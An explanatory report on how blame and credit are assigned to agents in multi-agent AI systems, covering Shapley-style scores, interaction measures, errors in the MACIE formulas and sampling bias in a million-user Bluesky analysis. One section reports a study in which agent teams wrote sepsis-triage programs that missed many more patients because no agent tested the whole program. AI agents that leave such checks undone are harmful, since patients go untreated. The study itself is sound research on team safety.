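The weighting made less difference than the intervention. The average rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values ranged from 0.66 for model replacement to 0.82 for removal. Some of this agreement comes from easy cases in which one agent is essential and both rules detect it. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the other agents fell by an average of 0.113.

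The rules disagree most when agents are redundant. On WorkBench, two of the five workers have the same job, handling customer records and emails. Like the lookouts in the courier team, they can cover for each other. For removal, the correlation between the two rules was 0.50 in independent teams and only 0.10 in decentralised ones. *Semantic Cooperative Games* also found limited agreement in a team of three medical agents, with a rank correlation of 0.575 over 50 questions. (It used Kendall's measure, which usually gives lower values than the one Lu and colleagues used.)

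These disagreements hardly mattered for deciding which agents to change. Lu and colleagues ranked agents using the leave-one-out, Shapley, Owen and Myerson rules. For each ranking, they changed the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on up to the whole team, and averaged the success rate over these steps. The averages for the four rules typically lay within 0.009 of each other, and the largest gap was 0.040. Across interventions and team structures, the same average ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. Leave-one-out scores also needed between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens.

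This test slightly understates the differences, because every ranking starts with the unchanged team and ends with all agents changed. With five agents, two of the six steps are therefore always the same. A small average difference can still matter to an agent's developer if the report names a single agent. In further experiments with other language models, leave-one-out and Shapley ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings and different agents first in the other eight.

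### Scoring the change that someone plans to make

A more serious mistake is to score one intervention and then carry out another. In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a stock-trading team of seven agents that improves its own prompts. The system calculates each agent's Shapley value by removing agents, with the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) as the outcome. If the lowest score is below a threshold, a language model reviews that agent's successes and failures and adds advice to its prompt, rather than removing the agent.

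An agent that contributes little may not gain much from a better prompt, though. Lu and colleagues compared HiveMind's rule with leave-one-out scores and Shapley values based on prompt improvement itself. When only one agent received a new prompt, the average success rate was 44.2% with HiveMind's rule, 48.0% with the leave-one-out scores, and 49.1% with the Shapley values. The difference was largest on WorkBench, where the new prompt raised success by 11 points with the leave-one-out scores and by 4 with HiveMind's rule.

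The comparison gives the prompt-based scores an advantage because they require an improved prompt for every agent before scoring starts, while HiveMind uses its scores to decide which prompt to improve. A developer who can't improve every prompt first would still need something like HiveMind's rule.

### A medical team judged on accuracy and on ethics

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the metric by auditing MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that works like a hospital consultation. A primary care doctor assigns the case to specialists, who discuss it while a lead physician summarises their views. One reviewer then checks the result for safety and ethics, and another stores the doctors' reasoning for later cases. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini.

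The researchers replaced the model behind one role at a time with Qwen 3.5 and calculated leave-one-out scores. They measured diagnostic accuracy on 100 MedQA questions, which resemble those in US medical licensing exams, and ethical reasoning on 200 MedEthicsQA questions.

The rankings by diagnostic accuracy and by ethics score were nearly the reverse of each other. Replacing the specialists' model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 percentage points, more than any other replacement. The safety reviewer was an exception, since replacing its model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8.

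Lu and colleagues then selected three roles whose original model seemed to harm the ethics score and add little to accuracy: the specialists, the primary care doctor and the reviewer who stores the reasoning. Replacing the model in all three raised the ethics score by 4 points and left accuracy unchanged. When they instead removed the three top-ranked agents, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points and accuracy fell slightly. The team of agents apparently benefited from having these roles, even if another model could fill them better.

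These differences are small. One point on MedQA is a single question, so another sample could easily give a different accuracy ranking. The 4-point gain in ethics is eight questions out of 200. Part of that gain may also come from choosing roles that happened to do well on these questions, because Lu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for testing the selected replacements, although they do describe one for the four main benchmarks.

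The audit changed the questions as well as the metric, and a change of questions alone can reorder a ranking. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested every combination of five components that developers add to a single agent. Reasoning ranked above reflection on questions that require combining several documents (Shapley values of 0.028 and 0.004), but below it on school mathematics (0.023 and 0.065). Tool use came first and planning last on both sets of questions. To isolate the effect of the metric, an auditor would have to score the same medical answers for both accuracy and ethics.

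### Can an analyst pick the culprit?

On one reading of these results, importance always depends on the question, which does no harm as long as the report makes the question clear. People need different rankings depending on whether they might lose the orchestrator, want to switch to a cheaper model or have time to rewrite one prompt. Lu and colleagues hold a similar view, and their prompt experiment supports it, since scores for the planned change led to better decisions.

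But stating the question isn't enough if the analyst chose it after seeing the answers. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, using explanations that tell a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the decision. In their example, the lender prefers the explanation that changes the fewest facts about the applicant, but that explanation includes a change of gender. To hide this, the lender switches to another reasonable measure of distance, under which an explanation based on income, employment and age ranks best. The lender can then publish the new measure, and an auditor who repeats the procedure will get the same explanation.

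In one test, a provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, but in eight of 100 cases the reported explanation was worse than another by the provider's own stated standard.

An analyst of a team has similar freedom, since four interventions, four weightings and two metrics give 32 possible rankings. The company that supplies the orchestrator's model could truthfully report that replacing it changes almost nothing, while the company that supplies the workers could truthfully report that losing the orchestrator does more damage than losing any other agent. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, warn that companies can use such freedom to avoid blame, for example when a carmaker chooses an explanation of a crash that points to human error. They see less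 danger when everyone has the same goal, as when engineers debug their own system.

However, an analyst can't make just any agent look important. The choice of weighting often makes little difference, so many of the 32 rankings will be nearly the same. The Coder on LiveCodeBench looks critical under both removal and replacement, so it would be hard to argue that the team depends more on its Planner. When a report is meant to guide a decision, that decision also determines the right intervention, and a reader can object if the scores are for a different one.

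This reply is convincing for engineering decisions but weaker for disputes about blame. After a failure, the parties may disagree about whether to compare an agent with its absence, with a better model or with a better prompt, and there is no planned change to determine which comparison to use. The choice of intervention also affected the results most in these experiments.

Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting such choices in advance, preferably through shared standards for each field, because auditors can't reliably detect selective reporting afterwards. For a team of agents, a contract could specify the intervention, any substitute model and the metric before anything goes wrong.

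## What do individual scores miss when agents interact?

Even if everyone agrees in advance on the intervention, the weighting and the metric, a list with one score per agent leaves out how the agents depend on each other. To measure this for two agents, i and j, an analyst holds the rest of the team fixed and compares four outcomes. The *interaction* between them is

I = Y(both) − Y(i only) − Y(j only) + Y(neither)

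where Y is the group outcome. The interaction is positive if each agent adds more when the other is present, negative if each adds less, and 0 if it makes no difference. Here are four teams of two:

| Team | Neither works | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate workers | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6, 6 |
| Complements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6, 6 |
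| Substitutes | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | −12 | 6, 6 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | −24 | 0, 0 |

Two agents each have a Shapley value of 6 whether they are separate workers, complements or substitutes. But an operator who gives up one agent loses 6 with separate workers, 12 with complements and nothing with substitutes.

In the exclusive-or team, two agents transmit on the same radio channel and jam each other if both are on. Each adds 12 to the outcome if it joins first and takes away 12 if it joins second, so both get a score of 0. Two agents that do nothing would also score 0, but switching off one of the radio agents raises the outcome from 0 to 12.

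### Interactions in larger teams

In a larger team, the interaction between two agents can depend on who else is working. In the courier team, the interaction between A and B is 12 when C is absent and 0 when C is on watch. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens set out for groups of any size in 1999, averages over these cases. For a pair it is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) )

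The sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither i nor j. The index is 6 for A paired with either lookout and −6 for the two lookouts paired together, so A complements each lookout and the lookouts substitute for each other. An analyst who has already measured every coalition to get exact Shapley values can calculate these indices without more runs.

Pairwise indices can miss interactions among three or more agents. Suppose three agents each control a switch for the same lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of them flip their switches, and having it on is worth 12. The interaction between any two agents is −24 when the third is absent and +24 when it is present, which averages to 0, so every pairwise index is 0. The Shapley values are 4 each. Three separate workers who earn 4 each would have the same Shapley values and pairwise indices. Only the three-way interaction, which is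 48 for the lamp and 0 for the workers, distinguishes the two cases. A complete description needs a term for every subset of agents, so it contains as many numbers as the analyst's original list of coalition values.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

An analyst who has only logs can't rerun the team without an agent, but can still measure how well the agents' actions predict the outcome. In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed splitting the information that two sources carry about a result into parts. *Unique* information is available from only one source, *redundant* information is available from either, and *synergistic* information is available only from both together. If the two radio agents switch on and off at random, the analyst can tell whether the message gets through by knowing what both did, but knowing what one did doesn't help to predict it, so all the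 information is synergistic.

Synergy in this sense doesn't mean cooperation. If each agent works half the time at random, information about the outcome is split the same way for complements and substitutes. In both teams, one agent's action provides 0.31 bits and the two actions together provide 0.81. The figures match because swapping "works" with "idles" and success with failure turns one team into the other, and the amount of information doesn't depend on these labels.

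The split also requires choosing a definition of redundancy, because the logs give only three quantities (the information from each agent alone and from both together), which are not enough to determine four parts. Researchers have proposed several definitions. Because the method measures prediction, two agents that react to the same weather can carry redundant information about an outcome that neither affects.

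### MACIE, from logs to a written explanation

Weinberg's MACIE includes interactions in a procedure that turns logs into text. It first learns a causal model of which states and actions influence which others. It then replaces one agent's actions with random ones and uses the model to simulate how the environment and the other agents would react. The agent's effect is the actual outcome minus the average outcome of five such simulations. MACIE can also sample coalitions to calculate Shapley values.

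MACIE calculates three scores for the whole group. The synergy index compares the team's outcome with the sum of what its members achieve alone. The second score measures how much information the agents' actions share. The third, the coordination score, is the average correlation between the team's actions at one step and at the step before. This seems a poor measure of coordination, because agents that ignore each other and keep repeating their own actions would score highly. Finally, MACIE ranks the agents and fills in sentence templates with each agent's percentage, the direction of its effect and the steps at which it mattered most.

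Weinberg tested MACIE on four small simulations whose agents followed simple greedy rules. Analysing all 90 episodes took about three seconds.

| Setting | Task | Episodes | Average outcome | Agents' effects | Synergy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | Two agents cross a grid, with a bonus if they reach their goals together | 25 | 7.69 | 4.87, 5.33 | −0.099 |
| Cooperative navigation | Three agents cover three landmarks without colliding | 20 | −73.44 | −6.60, −9.41, −10.46 | 0.461 |
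| Predator and prey | Two predators chase prey | 20 | 0 | −8.33, 3.33 | −1.000 |
| Traffic | Three traffic lights try to reduce congestion | 25 | −4.53 | −1.08, −0.54, −0.71 | 0.335 |

Weinberg concludes that the agents in cooperative navigation and traffic gained from working together, while the predators severely hindered each other. The published formulas don't support these conclusions. The algebra below is this report's own and applies to the November 21, 2025 version of the paper.

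### Checking MACIE's formulas

MACIE's score for a pair of agents is

σ = Y(all) − Y(without i and j) − φᵢ − φⱼ

If φᵢ is the single-agent effect, Y(all) − Y(without i), this becomes

σ = −( Y(all) − Y(without i) − Y(without j) + Y(without i and j) )

which is the standard interaction with its sign reversed. The complements in the first table score 12 − 0 − 12 − 12 = −12, which MACIE describes as interference. The substitutes score 12 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 12, which it describes as cooperation. Using Shapley values for φ doesn't fix this. In a team of two they always sum to Y(all) − Y(neither), so σ would be 0 for every such team.

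In one GridWorld experiment, Weinberg reports single-agent effects of 4.20 and 5.80 and a total effect of 10.20, so σ is 0.20 and the standard interaction is −0.20. The negative interaction means that the two agents overlapped slightly. Weinberg gives a similar σ of 0.15 for GridWorld but interprets it as a modest benefit of coordination.

The synergy index has a different problem. Its formula is

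SI = ( Y(all) − Σ Y(i alone) ) / max( Y(all), Σ Y(i alone) )

When an agent works "alone" in MACIE, the other agents still act, but at random. Each solo outcome therefore includes b, the baseline outcome of a completely random team. If n agents don't interact, the team's outcome includes b once and the sum of the solo outcomes includes it n times, so the numerator is −(n − 1) × b instead of 0.

The predators' effects sum to −5 and the team's outcome is 0, so b is 5, provided that the effects sum to the total effect, as Weinberg states. If the predators did not interact, their solo outcomes would be 5 − 8.33 = −3.33 and 5 + 3.33 = 8.33, which sum to 5. The index would then be (0 − 5) / 5 = −1, which is the published value. Two predators with no effect on each other would therefore produce the same index that appears to show extreme interference. Any team with an outcome of 0 and a positive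 solo total has an index of −1.

A corrected numerator would compare gains over the baseline:

( Y(all) − b ) − Σ ( Y(i alone) − b )

This changes the conclusion for cooperative navigation, which Weinberg describes as the strongest case of positive emergence. The outcomes there are negative, so the denominator is negative too, and a positive index means the team did worse than the sum of the solo outcomes. Perhaps the program used absolute values in the denominator, which would restore the intended meaning of the sign. But with a baseline of about −47, the index implies an expected outcome without interaction of 43.7 under the printed formula, or −42.3 with absolute values. The actual outcome of −73.4 is worse than either. The same calculation for traffic also gives a negative interaction.

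Finally, MACIE turns the effects into shares by dividing each one by the sum of their absolute values. The formula keeps the sign, so the predators should have −71.4% and 28.6%. Weinberg's table omits the minus sign, which makes the first predator look like the main contributor, although replacing it with a random agent raised the outcome from 0 to 8.33. In cooperative navigation and traffic, the percentages are shares of harm, but they look like the shares of benefit in GridWorld. Weinberg makes this mistake in the paper's discussion, saying that all the traffic agents contributed positively. Reporting the effects with their signs and units, instead of shares, would make the results harder to misread.

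These errors are easy to correct, and reporting interactions next to individual effects is still a good idea. But none of the four tests included a team whose true interactions were known, so they couldn't have revealed a wrong sign.

### A bias that single agents don't show

Interactions of this kind compare an agent's presence with its absence. Agents can also change each other's behaviour over time, as in the naming game, where Ashery and colleagues traced a group's preference for one letter to the way agents responded to their recent history. They ran the two-letter game 40 times with each of four language models, and also tested the models' first picks with an empty memory:

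| Model | First picks of the group's favoured letter | Runs that settled on it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-pick percentages differs significantly from 50%. Single Llama 3 agents leaned slightly away from the letter that all 40 groups adopted, which suggests that the groups were not amplifying an individual preference too small to detect. The evidence of a group preference is weaker for Claude, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

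The researchers found that Llama 3.1 agents picked the favoured letter, M, 50.8% of the time in their first round, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. Agents then saw M more often in successful rounds and repeated it, so its lead grew until everyone used it. Someone who extrapolated from the second round, when M was below 50%, would have predicted the wrong letter.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that results like these could come from data leakage, meaning that such games were already in the models' training data. Leakage could help explain why the agents reach agreement at all, but it less naturally explains the bias, which also appeared when Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings and reworded the instructions.

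A single agent's influence also depended on what the group was already doing. Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one such agent was enough to overturn the weaker letter, but overturning the stronger letter took six. An analyst testing these agents one at a time would find that the same behaviour was decisive in one group but had little effect in the other.

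### A check that nobody runs

In the naming game it made no practical difference which letter won, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a case where the group's behaviour could lead to deaths. They asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model as the single agent. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

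With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its gap on one task predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another task.

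The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviours:

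| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, helped in some other way, probably by making the coders more cautious. Neither having agents review each other's work nor telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety reliably closed the gap.

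Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the 84% is not a causal estimate, because they assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the testing and fixing. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each program's performance, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation is much weaker for the recommender task than for the sepsis task, because the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap in the recommender task and a safety lead alone hardly helped.

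Scores for the individual coders would be little use here. Any of the nine agents could have run the missing test, so removing one coder wouldn't have changed whether someone ran it. Dividing the blame equally would give each agent one ninth. Neither result would suggest appointing a safety lead, because the problem lay in how the manager divided the work.

### When a group can be modelled as one agent

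People often describe a group as if it were one agent, as when they say a company wants to enter a market. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test for when this is justified. The group counts as an agent if a model in which the group pursues a goal correctly predicts the group's behaviour, including after someone intervenes in the system.

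The test needs a detailed model of the members and a simpler model of the group. One rule, τ, translates the members' behaviour into the group's behaviour, and another, ω, translates an intervention on the members into an intervention on the group. The simpler model is valid if, for every intervention y that it covers,

P( τ(V) after y ) = P( V* after ω(y) )

where V stands for the variables in the detailed model and V* for those in the simpler one. In other words, intervening on the members and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and intervening on the group. The group must also choose the best available action for its supposed goal in every situation the model covers. To exclude empty cases, such as a rock that "wants" nothing, its behaviour must change in response to at least some changes elsewhere in the system.

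Jørgensen and colleagues use a common reinforcement learning design as their main example. An actor chooses the action that a critic rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither is trying to maximise the reward, but the researchers prove that in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves exactly like a single agent trying to maximise it.

Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.6. The critic learns these probabilities and the actor picks the second action. If either of them acts at random, the average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.45, so each has a Shapley value of 0.075 and their interaction is 0.15. These scores correctly describe the actor and critic as complements, but they don't predict what happens if the two probabilities are swapped. The group model predicts that the pair will switch to the first action.

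A shared goal isn't enough to make a group an agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a reward of 1 if both choose 0, a reward of 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both have chosen 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair would behave like that agent only if each member assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt to its choice.

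Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline of no change.

When each country chose the level preferred by its median voter, the group model's error was 88.6% lower than the comparison's. It was 95.0% lower under a system that maximises the citizens' total benefit, but a country under that system is mathematically guaranteed to act as the assumed kind of agent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% higher. This result is weak evidence about agency, because no model could predict which citizen would be chosen.

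They also prove that a group isn't an agent in the required sense if each member's policy stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system, as long as the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. A team trained once and then frozen would therefore fail the test, however well its members work together, unless the model also includes the training.

Calling the sepsis team an agent that values savings more than lives passes the test only if it predicts how the team would respond to new circumstances, such as whether it would treat more patients if treatment became cheaper. A team that never checked its program might not respond at all. Srinivasan and colleagues kept the costs the same in every run, so their results can't show which description is right.

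## Does it matter which agents are sampled and how they are grouped?

Earlier studies that used Shapley values or similar scores covered at most about 1,000 agents, so anyone explaining the behaviour of a million agents has had to study a small sample and assume that the result carries over. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* tests this assumption with a much faster method related to the Shapley value. In its main example, the choice of sample doubles the share of the outcome attributed to the most prominent agents.

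### Fading in all the agents at once

The Shapley value adds agents one at a time, in many different orders. The *Aumann–Shapley value*, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, instead raises all the agents together from the baseline to what they really did, like lights on a single dimmer switch. Let zᵢ be a number that describes what agent i did, z⁰ the baseline, f the group outcome and τ the position of the dimmer, from 0 to 1. The score of agent i is

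φᵢ = (zᵢ − z⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ ( z⁰ + τ(z − z⁰) ) dτ

The first factor is how much agent i's value has to increase, and the integral is the outcome's average sensitivity to agent i over that increase. If several numbers describe each agent, the analyst calculates a score for each number and adds the scores.

For example, three agents have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2, and the baseline is 0. The outcome is the sum of the products of all pairs, divided by 9 (the number of agents squared). This gives (1 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 5/9. When the dimmer is at τ, the outcome's sensitivity to Agent 3 is τ × (1 + 1) / 9. Since τ averages 1/2, the average sensitivity is 1/9, and Agent 3 scores 2 × 1/9 = 2/9. The other two score 1/6 each, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

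The ordinary Shapley value gives the same scores here because it splits each pair's product equally. The two values agree whenever the outcome changes linearly as any one agent is gradually added while the others stay fixed. Otherwise they can differ, but the Aumann–Shapley value still satisfies the Shapley axioms.

This method is fast because it doesn't need any coalitions. Software can calculate the outcome's sensitivity to every agent in one pass over the data, and about 30 positions of the dimmer are usually enough, however many agents there are, so twice as many agents take about twice as long. Some outcomes also have an exact formula for the integral. With one such formula, scoring a million users took 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for sampled Shapley values on the same computer.

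In return, the outcome has to be a smooth formula applied to recorded data. As with replayed actions, the scores don't show how other agents would have reacted to a change. The paper acknowledges that a large score doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### A million users and a hundred

The researchers applied the method to 14 days of public data from the social network Bluesky in April 2026. After they removed likely bots, the data covered 1,671,587 active users. These users are people rather than simulated agents, but simulations of social media try to reproduce networks like this one. The five topics were Mythos (technology), Trump's tariffs, the Masters golf tournament, Earth Day and WrestleMania.

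For each topic, three numbers describe a user: the logarithms of their followers, their posts on the topic and the replies those posts received, with 1 added to each count first. The group outcome is one of four indicators:

- **Linear:** the average over all users of the sum of their three numbers.
- **Heat:** log(1 + the product of the averages of the three numbers).
- **Variance:** the variance of the users' sums.
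- **Gini:** half the average gap between two users' sums.

The researchers divided users into the 1% with the most followers, the next 9% and the remaining 90%. To imitate a typical small study, they took the 5% of users who were most visible, judged by followers and activity on the topic, and drew 100 of them at random. For comparison, they also drew 100 from the whole population. These are the shares of the heat indicator for Mythos, averaged over ten draws for each type of sample:

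| Users included | Top 1% | Next 9% | Bottom 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,671,587 | 3.7% | 19.9% | 76.4% |
| 100 of the most visible | 11.3% | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| 100 at random | 0.8% | 9.7% | 89.5% |

The two upper tiers account for 24% of the total in the full data and 48% in the sample of the most visible users. The top 1%'s share also rose in all 20 combinations of topic and indicator. For heat, the gains of 5 to 9 percentage points are about as large as the variation between draws, so the consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any single topic. Enlarging the sample of most visible users hardly helps, since the top 1% still account for 10.7% in a sample of 10,000.

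The random samples also seem to give the wrong answer, but the paper's conclusion that only scale closes the gap is too strong. Only about 5,000 to 10,000 users were active on each topic, so 100 random users will more often than not include none of them. Heat is then zero, and there is nothing to divide. The shares in the last row are close to the proportions of users in each tier, which is what an equal split among users would give.

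The Gini indicator doesn't have this problem. The top 1% carried 4.5% of it in the random samples and 5.7% in the full data, but the ten samples happened to contain about eight users from the top 1% instead of the expected ten, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. A small random sample seems noisy rather than biased here. This is closer to the paper's stated limits, which restrict the result to biased samples rather than small samples in general.

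The choice of baseline also matters. In a test with 10,000 users, the ranking of users was almost identical whether the baseline was zero or the average user. When the baseline was each user's behaviour on the first day, the rank correlation with the other two rankings fell to 0.10.

### Totals and shares per head

The bottom 90% of users account for 76.4% of the heat indicator, so one could accurately report that ordinary users drove the conversation. Per user, however, their share is only 0.85 times what it would be if everyone counted equally, compared with 3.7 times for the top 1%. It would be equally accurate to report that a prominent user counted more than four times as much as an ordinary one. The group total shows where most of the activity came from, but someone who can contact only a few users needs the share per user.

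The visible sample changes these two measures in opposite directions. On average, 19.5 of its 100 users belonged to the top 1%. They carried 11.3% of the heat, which is only 0.6 of an equal share. The other indicators for Mythos show the same pattern:

| Indicator | Top 1%'s share, all users | Top 1%'s share, visible sample | Multiple of an equal share, all users | Multiple of an equal share, visible sample |
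|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.1% | 22.5% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Heat | 3.7% | 11.3% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Variance | 9.7% | 78.3% | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| Gini | 5.7% | 63.5% | 5.7 | 3.3 |

The top tier's total rises because the sample contains about twenty times as many of its members as it should. Each member stands out less because the other users in the sample are also prominent or unusually active. The paper also attributes most of the shift to sampling, since a shift of about 20 points appears even with the linear indicator.

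The large total for ordinary users also depends on the logarithms. Under the heat indicator, a user's share is the average of their shares of everyone's log followers, log posts and log replies. The log is 13.8 for a user with a million followers and 4.6 for a user with 100, so 10,000 times as many followers count only three times as much. With raw follower counts, the top 1% would account for much more of that part of the score. The finding that the bottom 90% account for most of the total is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose to measure reach, though this doesn't make the logarithm wrong.

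### When one correction factor is enough

A researcher with a biased sample might hope to fix the scores by multiplying them all by the same number. The paper proves when this is guaranteed to work. Let φ̃ᵢ be agent i's share of the total in the full population, and φ̃ᵢˢ its share in a sample S. If the outcome is an average over agents,

f = (1/n) × Σ μ(zᵢ)

then there is a number c such that

φ̃ᵢˢ = c × φ̃ᵢ for every agent i in the sample

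The function μ can be any smooth function of what one agent did. For outcomes that aren't averages of this kind, the guarantee fails. The three agents with activity levels of 1, 1 and 2 show both cases, if the sample contains only Agents 1 and 3:

| Outcome | Agent | Share in full group | Share in sample | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Average activity | 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
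| Products of pairs | 1 | 3/10 | 1/2 | 5/3 |
| Products of pairs | 3 | 4/10 | 1/2 | 5/4 |

When the outcome depends on pairs, leaving out Agent 2 affects the other two agents differently, so no single factor can correct both shares. The theorem doesn't prove that every such outcome fails with every sample. The researchers also measured the failure on Bluesky. They found the best single factor for each visible sample and divided the remaining error by the size of the sample's scores. This relative error was zero, apart from rounding, for the linear indicator, 0.10 to 0.30 for heat, about 0.9 for variance and almost 1 for Gini.

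The variance indicator shows that the error comes from the sample's average. A user's score is proportional to g × (g − m), where g is the sum of the user's three numbers and m is the average of g over everyone included. The average is higher in a visible sample, so a user who is above average on Bluesky can fall below average in the sample and get a negative score. Random samples have roughly the right average, so their error was only 0.046 with 100 users and 0.0016 with 100,000.

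Even when a correction factor exists, a researcher who has only the sample can't calculate it, because it equals the full population's total divided by the sample's total (4/3 in the example). It also multiplies every score by the same amount, so the top 1% would still have 22.5% of the sample's linear total. Weighting each tier by its size in the full population, as pollsters do, is a better way to estimate a tier's share. This works for the linear indicator if the sampled members of each tier are typical of that tier, which is doubtful for users picked because they were visible.

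Members of the visible samples ranked in almost the same order as they did in the full data, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. But the samples contained practically none of the ten highest-scoring users on Bluesky.

### Why a small society isn't a sample of a large one

The 100 sampled users had all acted as part of a network of more than a million. A simulation that contains only 100 agents has a further problem, because agents may do different things in a smaller society. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, break down the effect of a social mechanism, such as gossip, in a population of N agents:

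E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) × Δⱼ(N) + interactions

Here qⱼ is how often information reaches a decision by route j, and Δⱼ is how much it changes the decision when it does. In one of their simulations with fixed rules, the victim of a selfish act told four randomly chosen agents. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and punishment almost disappeared, even though the agents still responded to gossip in exactly the same way. When a public record replaced the gossip, the share stayed near 0.93 and punishment continued.

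The same thing happened with language-model agents. Gossip led to ten punishments in a group of eight, but in a group of 64 it didn't reach any of 945 decisions. "It punishes partners it has heard bad things about" would correctly explain the agents in both groups, but would help explain the behaviour of only the smaller group.

In the simulations with fixed rules, Wu and Xiao could roughly predict the population size at which gossip would fail. It was proportional to the number of agents told multiplied by how long they remembered, as long as memory had no other limit. Language models are harder to predict because their responses depend on how the prompt is worded. Wu and Xiao detected no effect of the stated population size when the prompt gave only the number of agents who had complained about a partner, but population size did affect the response when the prompt also gave the percentage.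 *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also reports that the strength and form of collective biases change with the number of agents, so tests at one size can miss problems at another.

### Groupings that reverse a comparison

Even with complete data, researchers have to decide how to group agents. On Bluesky, the top 1% of users by followers carried 3.7% of the heat for Mythos, compared with 14.0% for the top 1% by number of posts and 12.1% for the top 1% by replies received. In the visible sample, the share of the most active posters was only slightly higher, at 16.4%, and the share of the most replied-to users was about the same. So the claim that small samples exaggerate the role of an elite holds mainly when the elite is defined by followers.

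A single figure can also combine groups that have little in common. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) analysed 2.19 million of its posts and found that 62.8% were commands and other messages for creating or claiming crypto tokens. Fewer than 4% of the agents posted both these messages and ordinary conversation. Overall, 28% of posts received a comment, which makes it look as if agents rarely respond to each other, but the figure was 8.2% for token posts and 61.3% for conversation. The overall median length of 107 characters also describes neither group well, because the median was 78 for token posts and 630 for conversation.

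In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared five Moltbook communities with five on Reddit. They trained a program to guess which community a text came from, and it was right 60.3% of the time for Moltbook and 74.1% for Reddit. The lower accuracy for Moltbook may reflect overlap in who posted, rather than agents writing in much the same way wherever they post. A third of the agents posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. When the researchers kept only agents and users who posted in a single community, accuracy rose to 80.2% for Moltbook and stayed at about 73.5% for Reddit, so the Moltbook communities were then easier to tell apart than the Reddit ones.

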